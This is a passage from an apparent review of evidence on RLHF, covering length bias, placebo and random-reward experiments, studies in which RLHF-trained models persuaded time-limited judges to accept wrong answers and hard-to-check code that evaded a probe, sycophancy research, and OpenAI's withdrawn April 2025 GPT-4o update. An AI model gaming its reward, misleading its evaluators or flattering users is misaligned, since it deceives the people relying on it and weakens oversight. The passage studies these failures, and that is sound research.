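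*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a forerunner of InstructGPT, shows the same bias toward length. People edited existing summaries to improve them, then other people and a 6.7B reward model compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made a summary longer, the reward model scored the edited version higher 89.2% of the time, and people preferred it 88.6% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the figures were 66.0% and 76.2%. The reward model favored the shortened versions about ten points less often than people did, although it was trained to predict human preferences.

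Harmlessness seems to be different. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and its scores fell slightly as answers grew longer, with a correlation of about −0.3. PPO against this reward model did not lengthen the answers. This is unsurprising because refusals are usually short, but it means length bias can't explain why RLHF models refuse more harmful requests. The outputs did eventually start to look strange, so models can probably exploit this reward in other ways.

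### Comparing answers of equal length

An evaluator can correct a win rate for length without retraining anything. Stiennon and colleagues used a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

probability that A beats B = σ( a + b · log₂( length of A / length of B ) )

The constant a measures how much better model A does for reasons other than length, and b measures how much each doubling of length helps. The evaluator estimates both from the judges' choices, then sets the two lengths equal. This makes the logarithm zero, so the length-controlled win rate is σ(a).

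Suppose judges compare an RLHF model with its SFT model on 1,000 prompts. On 600 of them, the RLHF answer is twice as long, and it wins 72% of the time. On the other 400, the answers are equally long, and the RLHF answer wins 56% of the time. The raw win rate is 65.6%. The regression gives a = 0.24 and b = 0.70, so the length-controlled win rate is σ(0.24), or 56%. Controlling for length therefore shrinks the RLHF model's lead over an even split from 15.6 points to 6.

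The gain shrank less in the actual summarisation study. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which labellers preferred the 6.7B RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones by about five points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between the RLHF and SFT models, and the RLHF model did better at every length. Labellers who rated particular qualities also scored its summaries higher for accuracy (whether their statements appeared in the original post), though the largest gain was in how much of the post they covered.

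This is some of the best evidence that RLHF improves more than length, because people judged the summaries and the control was the SFT model. But the researchers asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, which left little room for padding. They also didn't give the SFT model extra demonstrations to match the labour spent on comparisons, because that would have cost too much. As in InstructGPT, the RLHF model therefore had more human data than its control.

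Open-ended chat offers far more room. AlpacaEval, a public benchmark, has GPT-4 Turbo judge answers to 805 instructions against a fixed set of answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that the same model could beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, and only 22.9% when told to be concise. They corrected the scores with

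probability of winning = σ( model term + φ · tanh(Δ) + instruction term )

Here Δ is the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The instruction term accounts for some requests being harder than others. Setting Δ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the corrected win rate. For the same pair of prompts, this rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

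The correction changed the public ranking considerably. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF or similar methods. Snorkel AI's DPO-trained Mistral 7B, with best-of-16 sampling, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%, while GPT-4 rose from 23.6% to 38.1%. The Snorkel model's answers were nearly twice as long as GPT-4's. *How RLHF works, part 2*, Lambert's 2024 Interconnects post, traces this to the training data. In many open datasets, GPT-4 picked the preferred answers, which tended to resemble its own long and orderly style, and training then made models more likely to write that way. A GPT-4 judge would be especially likely to reward that style.

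GPT-4 had been through RLHF too, so the correction doesn't show that RLHF in general only adds length. The leaderboard also doesn't compare each model with its own SFT checkpoint. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, so the corrected ranking better predicts what people like. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena users may judge by surface features and overlook factual errors.

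Matching for length can also remove real differences in quality. If the longer answer covers an exception that the shorter one omits, the extra length is part of what makes it better, and the regression can't distinguish that from padding. Matching for length also leaves in the effects of headings, lists and a confident tone. WildBench, another benchmark with AI judges, also corrects for length. Dubois and colleagues point out that an evaluator could add lists and other features to the same regression. For each added feature, the evaluator would again have to decide what counts as content.

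Correcting for length is also statistically difficult when one model almost always writes longer answers, because few comparisons are of equal length and the corrected win rate depends on the shape of the curve. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving only its best ones whole. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% by attributing the losses to length. Their published version limits the size of the length effect, which lowered the figure to 12.2%.

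### Training on length alone

A placebo reward avoids some of these problems because it changes the training but not the evaluation. Singhal and colleagues first trained Llama 7B with ordinary PPO. To estimate how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers, they grouped answers into 20-token length bands and measured the increase within each band. On WebGPT, the increase within bands was only 2% of the total. It was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit.

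They then dropped the reward model and trained on

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

where L is a target length of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. The reward is highest when an answer hits the target, whatever it says. AI judges compared each model with the SFT model on 500 prompts per dataset. In the table, average length in tokens follows each win rate.

| Comparison model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
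|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about four points, so the length reward did as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. PPO training could therefore produce what the judges liked about the models without any information about preferences.

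Length alone, however, doesn't explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT the length-trained model wrote about half as much as the standard PPO model and won nearly as often. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced more text than length training did on WebGPT and RLCD, but almost no gain. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty matters because it discourages repetitive text, the easiest way to reach a target length, so the model may have to become more descriptive instead. The experiment doesn't test this directly. PPO may also make a model's sampling less erratic whatever the reward, and the judges may have favored answers with fewer stray sentences.

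The placebo was also compared with a weak learned reward. The WebGPT reward model was right on only 61.5% of pairs, so PPO could learn little from it beyond length. A larger 13B reward model was only slightly more accurate. On Stack, better data helped. PPO against the length-balanced reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and judges preferred them to the standard PPO model's answers 57% of the time. The same change made the RLCD model worse, with a win rate of 44%. PPO can therefore learn more than length from a learned reward, but an ordinary win rate over the SFT model isn't enough to tell whether it has.

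All of these models are small and old, the judges were simulated, and only WebGPT used human comparisons collected for training. We can't assume that a length reward would match the reward models of a current commercial lab. But the experiment shows that a reward that doesn't measure quality can produce a gain of about eight points over SFT, which many papers would report as successful alignment.

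### Random rewards in mathematics

Mathematics allows a stricter placebo test, because a program can check whether the trained model's answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on maths questions and varied only the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding matches to a chosen wrong answer by 24.1, rewarding answers at random by 21.4, and rewarding any answer in the required box by 13.8.

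A coin toss decided the random reward for each answer, so the model received no information about which answers were right. It still gained nearly three-quarters as much as it did with the true reward. The result depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, though rewarding correct answers still helped the OLMo models.

Shao and colleagues explain the gain by a detail of the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each question and gives each an advantage A, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. A positive A makes the answer more likely and a negative A makes it less likely. With coin-toss rewards these pushes should cancel out on average. But for each token, GRPO maximises

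min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the answer, and clip keeps ρ within the stated limits. Once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, a positive A has no further effect, but a negative A still pushes the probability down. Below 1 − ε, only upward pushes remain.

Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 cannot pass the upper limit, which would be 1.08, but it can fall below the lower limit of 0.72 and be pushed back up. A token with a probability of 0.1 can pass either limit. On average, therefore, random rewards strengthen the model's most common behavior.

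Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Without any training, starting each of the model's answers with a sentence saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. When the researchers removed clipping from the training, random rewards no longer raised accuracy reliably, though accuracy in individual runs could still rise or fall by chance.

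Other researchers dispute this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in the pretraining data (contamination). According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that the training switches Qwen from reasoning to recalling stored answers. Shao and colleagues' own results partly fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage and the other rewards raised scores by at most 4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training questions, which come from the dataset Shao and colleagues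 used, don't overlap with Qwen's sources, but this is a weak defence if the model has memorised the test questions.

Contamination can't fully explain the gains either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen. They took one checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining and another from just after the start of midtraining, which uses task-focused text. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points and the earlier checkpoint's by 2.9. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the later one gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6.

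Individual runs varied widely around these averages. In the second case, the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average, but the best of its 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80%. A researcher who ran the experiment once, or reported the best run, could easily credit the reward for a result that came from the starting model and chance.

Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, some training runs raised a midtraining checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run passed 23%. The training apparently brought out an ability the model already had, and the instruction was enough for this even without real questions.

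### From maths scores to safety and honesty

These results don't carry over directly to alignment. The experiments replaced a reward for correct answers, so they didn't test a reward model or human comparisons. They also mostly started from base models, whereas RLHF normally starts after SFT. The SFT version of OLMo 2 gained nothing from random rewards, and Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning improved little with almost any reward.

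Strengthening a model's habits improves its maths only when the habits are good. PPO clips its updates in the same way as GRPO, so RLHF could have a similar bias towards existing habits. If an SFT model usually declines dangerous requests, random rewards might make it decline more consistently and look safer. If it usually agrees with a user's mistaken claims, the same training might make it more sycophantic. Whether random rewards help or harm would then depend on the behaviour, and we couldn't predict which from a maths score.

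None of these placebo experiments measured safety or honesty. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's helpfulness-only models and the reversed labels in *Value Drifts*, which suggest that the content of the comparisons matters. Neither study shows how much of the safety improvement would remain if the reward model had learned from shuffled labels. Shuffling keeps the answers and the amount of training the same but removes the information about which answer people preferred.

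The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers routinely use spurious rewards as a control and test several model families. These controls would add a modest amount of work to an RLHF study, since random rewards need no labels and length-based rewards need only a word count.

### Style as part of helpfulness

Many practitioners object to treating style as a nuisance to remove. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the RLHF textbook, Lambert argues that style is inseparable from what an answer conveys, and that a model that is more pleasant to use is a better product. Lambert compares how Tülu 3 70B explains RLHF before and after DPO. The two answers contain much the same information, but the later one is longer and organized into headed lists, and a beginner might well learn more from it.

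Good style can also mean less text. Lambert thinks Llama 3's assistants are popular on Chatbot Arena partly because they are more succinct than their rivals. Starling Beta, an open model trained with PPO, rose ten places there while its answers grew longer, which suggests that readers found the extra length useful. If clearer writing lets a user find the right step in a set of instructions, a length-controlled score may understate how much RLHF helped.

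Lambert also writes that many researchers pushed preference training so far that small models appeared to beat GPT-4 on automatic benchmarks but performed poorly in ordinary use. The developers of the first Qwen models reported that DPO raised human preference ratings and lowered benchmark scores. Lambert also accepts that long answers can seem more trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. Presentation might then persuade judges of things that aren't true, which is different from helping them read.

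The defence of style therefore works for claims about usefulness and user satisfaction. A developer who says that people prefer the RLHF model, or find its answers easier to follow, doesn't need to show that the advantage survives a correction for length. The defence doesn't help a developer who says that RLHF made a model more truthful or safer, because a tidy answer can contain the same false statement or dangerous instruction as an untidy one. It also gives limited support to the claim that human comparisons were needed to improve style, since in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, training towards a target length did just as well with the judges.

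## Whether people approve of better answers or more convincing ones

If judges can like an answer for its presentation, RLHF might also teach a model to make wrong answers look right. A win rate can't detect this, because it counts a vote for a convincing wrong answer the same as a vote for a correct one. Researchers need tasks with known answers, so that they can compare what people accept with what is correct.

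### Truth, human judgement and the learned score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward depends on the true answer, the human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time, and the training reward is an automatic stand-in for that verdict, usually a reward model. Because the reward model learned from people, an answer that exploits its weaknesses may also exploit people's weaknesses, which would raise approval even if correctness doesn't improve.

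A little arithmetic shows how strong this temptation can be. Let c be the share of a model's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that judges accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept (the false positive rate). Then

approval = c · t + (1 − c) · f

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and judges accept 70% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then 55%. To raise it to 65% by being right more often, the model would have to increase its share of correct answers from 50% to 83%. Approval would also reach 65% if judges began to accept 60% of the wrong answers. Each extra percentage point of correctness raises approval by only 0.3 points, because judges accept correct answers only 30 points more often than wrong ones. The worse judges are at telling right from wrong, the smaller this increase is.

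### Judges with three minutes or ten

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. QuALITY asks questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. They reduced each question to two options, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct option. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 hidden tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

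For QuALITY, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on human answers and arguments, then trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's evaluations of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For APPS they did the same with a 7B coding model, but had too few human evaluations to fit a reward model. In a pilot, judges had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts almost as well (0.59) as the judges' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Because the reward came from automated tests rather than human feedback, the APPS experiment is RLHF only by analogy.

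Human judges evaluated the finished models. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer. They had the passage on screen, but reading all of it at an ordinary pace would take about 15 minutes. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The judges earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know which model had produced an answer, and never saw the same question twice. Each task had 250 questions.

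| Setting | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the models gained approval without getting better at the task. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the comparison isn't distorted by one version facing harder cases. With the task-specific reward, the judges' error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than chance. If about half the answers were correct, this means the judges accepted wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones. A developer who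 relied on these judges would have rewarded the wrong behaviour from then on.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, so a few gullible judges can't explain the result. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, since the readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

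The judges' comments suggest that before RLHF, the model often argued for one option and ended up supporting the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was relevant. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on their own tests. One RLHF program passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the hidden tests, but its clear layout let judges find the error. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. This kind of probe had detected deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model's wrong programs.

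### Training on the true answer

An appendix to the same paper reports an oracle arm, in which the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning but rewarded the model only when its choice was correct or its program passed every hidden test. Judges then evaluated the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose, which shows that the training code could improve a model's correctness when the reward depended on it. Approval rose only slightly or even fell, so this model gained less approval than the one trained with a reward that imitated human judgement, even though it was right more often. Its false positives also increased much less. This is the study's most direct evidence that the choice of reward, more than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers persuasive.

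The comparison has a weakness on QuALITY, where the oracle rewarded only the choice of answer, not the argument for it. Training therefore did not encourage good explanations, and many judges chose "not sure", which counted as disapproval. Low approval there may partly reflect poor explanations of right answers. The programming task involved no separate explanation, and judges became more confident and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

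### A reward model that never saw the story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to extend this work and reports problems in its code. In its replication of the QuALITY experiment, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly during training, as in the original. But the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published SFT checkpoint already answered B on 88.5% of questions.

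The reward models received the question, the two options and the language model's response, but not the story, so they could not check a quotation or a claim about the plot. The language model received the story, but the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it found that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The language model therefore had to guess most of the time, and the reward model could only assess how plausible the guess sounded.

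They then repaired the setting with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story and, because Llama 2 can't read such long inputs, switched the language model to the newer Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the language model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. (A training curve in their appendix shows a rise from 36% to 70%.) The reward still came from a model of human preferences, and optimising it made the answers much more accurate when both models had the whole story.

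In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story must account for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The small decline in the original experiment therefore also depended on the older model or the old prompts, and they didn't test which.

This is a serious objection to the QuALITY results, though it doesn't overturn the whole study. Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three settings. They also found truncation in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete and the model could write at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they didn't retrain that model, which produced the largest rise in approval. They also ran no human study. A model that is right 72% of the time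 could still defend its wrong answers more persuasively than before, and only human judges could show whether it does.

The original researchers replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that many developers have to shorten their inputs. They stood by calling the effect unintended because they hadn't prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly.

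The reply is partly convincing. When a task becomes too hard for people to supervise, they may be in a similar position to a reward model without the story, and the experiment is a fair warning about that case. But the study's own judges had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. The shortened stories have nothing to do with human weakness. The paper also describes its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline, so readers would not have guessed that the evidence was missing. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs.

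The original study lacked an informed reward, meaning one based on human judgement with access to the evidence. Wen and colleagues compared an uninformed reward with a perfect one. That comparison can't show whether human judgement itself misdirects training or does so only when the judges lack the facts. The repaired experiment supplies most of the missing arm and suggests that access to the facts matters a great deal, but it leaves out the human verdicts that made the original study valuable.

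### Whether base models flatter too

Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, is the most studied way of winning approval without being right. The early evidence didn't fit the obvious explanation, that RLHF produces sycophancy because people tend to like agreement. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions from invented users who first described themselves and their views. Larger models sided with the user more often, with or without RLHF, and the amount of RLHF made little difference.

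The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated one of these tests on OpenAI's models in 2023 and got a different result. The base model davinci gave the user's view an average probability of 53.7%, where 50% would mean no bias, and larger base models were no more biased. Adding the exact words Anthropic had used to start the model's answer raised the figure only to 56.7%. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 clearly sided with the user. But OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show that RLHF is necessary for sycophancy either. Nobody has fully explained why the two companies' base models differ.

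Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that much of the disagreement comes from treating two behaviours as one. A model may give weight to a claim included in the prompt with the question, or it may abandon an answer it has already given because the user objects. The team measured both behaviours at 13 checkpoints of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants.

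Their method also corrects a flaw in the usual measure, the share of answers that change. For a multiple-choice question, they define

gap = log p(the model's own answer) − log p(the suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

The answer can switch to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, a gap of 2.1 in natural log probability. A push of 2.5 changes its answer. If post-training moves those probabilities to 98% and 0.5%, the gap becomes 5.3 and a push of 4 does not change the answer, so the trained model looks more resistant even though the suggestion moves it further.

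This is roughly what happened with claims in the prompt. Post-training made models hold their answers much more firmly, so they changed fewer of them, but it didn't generally reduce how strongly a claim pushed them toward an answer. The base models already ranked sources sensibly, giving a professor more weight than a stranger who is usually wrong. Ten such comparisons, each run on four datasets with five pairs of base and post-trained models, gave 200 cases, and in 196 of them the same source had more weight before and after post-training. The effect of a claim is partly mechanical, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's recommendation.

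The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even among answers held equally firmly. The finished assistants gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly. If the user named another option, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

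Supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce this behaviour. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT model gave way most readily and DPO reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 the problem grew at every stage. Both families used DPO for preference training, so the study can't show what RLHF in the strict sense would add. The evidence on base models is also mixed. Yao and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which small base models dropped their answers about half the time when challenged, and one in which the behaviour grew mainly during preference training. In their own tests, they scored a single-letter answer after at most two turns, and they dropped OLMo 2's base model from the conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter.

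### What human comparisons reward

RLHF could remove sycophancy that a model learned in earlier training if the reward clearly penalised it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the reward does this. It first showed that sycophancy was common in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged a correct answer. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also praised the same argument more when the user claimed to like it. All five had learned from human feedback, so this part of the study has no control arm and can't identify the cause.

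The researchers then had GPT-4 mark 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data for 23 features, and used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the labellers' choices with the others held constant. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. The labellers also favoured truthful answers, so these two preferences conflicted whenever a user was wrong.

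Optimising for such comparisons had mixed results. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated their mistakes. Both habits were present before that stage, so earlier training was partly responsible. Best-of-n sampling from a version of Claude 1.3, using the same reward model, made the repeated mistakes less common. That repetition rose in one case and fell in the other suggests that the starting model and the training prompts also matter. The reward was only partly based on human judgements, since the preferences about harmlessness came from AI.

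A more controlled test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers produced a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The Claude 2 reward model scored the persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access were also less likely to prefer truthful answers as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't always tell which answer was true. Flattery can't explain their choices, because they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs.

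This study also has an oracle arm. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used different reward models to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, an oracle that always preferred truthful answers still picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because sometimes there was no truthful answer to pick. The Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's prompt improved its choices, so it could detect some of the falsehoods it had rewarded. We can't infer much about ordinary use from these percentages, because the model answering the questions was told to be sycophantic. But the gap between the oracle and the reward model is still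 good evidence that part of the problem lies in what the reward model favours.

### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes this worse. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Ideal RLHF reweights the starting model's responses by w = e^(r/β), so the new rate of agreement is the average of A · w divided by the average of w, both taken over those responses. Subtracting the old rate gives

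change in agreement = Cov(A, w) / average of w

The covariance is positive when agreeing responses have larger weights on average than correcting ones. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, β is 0.5, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Agreement rises to 54%. If agreeing responses instead score 0.5 lower, it falls to 14%. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, the reward that favours agreement raises this to just 2.7%, so a model that already corrects almost every time has some protection.

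When optimisation is strong, average reward alone doesn't determine whether training increases or reduces agreement. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −1 and the other 10% score +3. The average agreeing response scores −0.6, worse than a correction. With β at 10, training reduces agreement slightly. With β at 1, training gives the few very persuasive responses so much weight that agreement increases. A developer who checked a lightly trained model would see an improvement and could easily miss that stronger optimisation reverses it.

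Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to the labellers. If a Bradley–Terry reward model fits their choices exactly, it gives agreeing responses higher rewards than corrections on average if and only if the average log-odds of labellers choosing the agreeing response, taken over all such pairs, is positive. Labellers can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a model that rewards corrections more on average. This happens, for example, if they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in ninety pairs but only 1% of the time in another ten.

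The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistake to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than the corresponding SFT model.

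The best-of-n result is more informative than the PPO comparison because it shows the same procedure having opposite effects depending on the reward. The PPO comparison uses the right control but doesn't show which feature of the training caused the increase. The figures also show that the reward favoured correction on most prompts, so these reward models don't favour flattery in general, and the overall effect of RLHF will depend on which prompts it trains on and how strongly it optimises. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to prevent any increase. The researchers prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training.

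They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. That person may well share the mistake in the question, so an answer that agrees with it looks correct to them. InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, which would have weakened this effect. The conjecture applies to people who rate a chatbot's replies to their own messages.

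### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had begun to train on ratings of that kind. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's longer explanation, describes how the update passed its checks.

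The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard offline evaluations and in its A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one and compare how they respond. A few expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks and gave more weight to the positive results from users.

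An A/B test is a controlled comparison, usually with far more people than any study of RLHF can recruit. Here the test measured approval, and users preferred the model that OpenAI soon had to withdraw. More users or a longer test might not have helped, since the new reward and the test both depended on what users liked.

The incident is weaker evidence about the cause, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. OpenAI's early view was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. Chandna and colleagues also note that learning from users differs from learning from paid annotators, who have instructions to follow and less reason to be pleased by compliments. To measure what the thumbs ratings contributed, OpenAI would have needed to compare the update with a version trained identically except for those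 ratings, using a test of sycophancy that didn't depend on users' approval.

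## Whether the improvement reaches behaviour that was not rewarded

A language model may improve only on the prompts and qualities that the labellers judged. An aligned model should also do better on qualities the labellers never considered and in situations the prompts never covered. Ideally, it would behave well for some reason other than getting a good score. A test that resembles the training, such as OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update, is unlikely to reveal what the training left out.

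### Five measures of trustworthiness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained three Pythia models (1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters) and Llama 7B on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned each base model on the preferred answers (SFT), then applied PPO and DPO separately to the fine-tuned model. At every stage they tested five narrower qualities. The table gives the average change from the base model to the PPO and DPO models.

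| Measure | What the score counts | Average change | Where most of it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations | None that is clear | Slight rise in SFT, slight fall afterwards |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with biased statements | 150% worse | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Immoral actions that the model fails to call immoral | 31% better | SFT, then further gains from PPO and DPO |
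| Truthfulness | Right answers on multiple-choice TruthfulQA | 25% worse | SFT |
| Privacy | Private details that the model reveals on request | 12% worse | PPO and DPO |

SFT caused most of the damage to bias and truthfulness, so these results are weak evidence against reinforcement learning. The toxicity results slightly favour preference training. A standard detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT imitates the preferred answers, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO also learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. In some pairs, however, the preferred answer was the more harmful one. When a user asked how to steal an identity, the preferred answer suggested malware, while the rejected one only asked how the user planned to do it.

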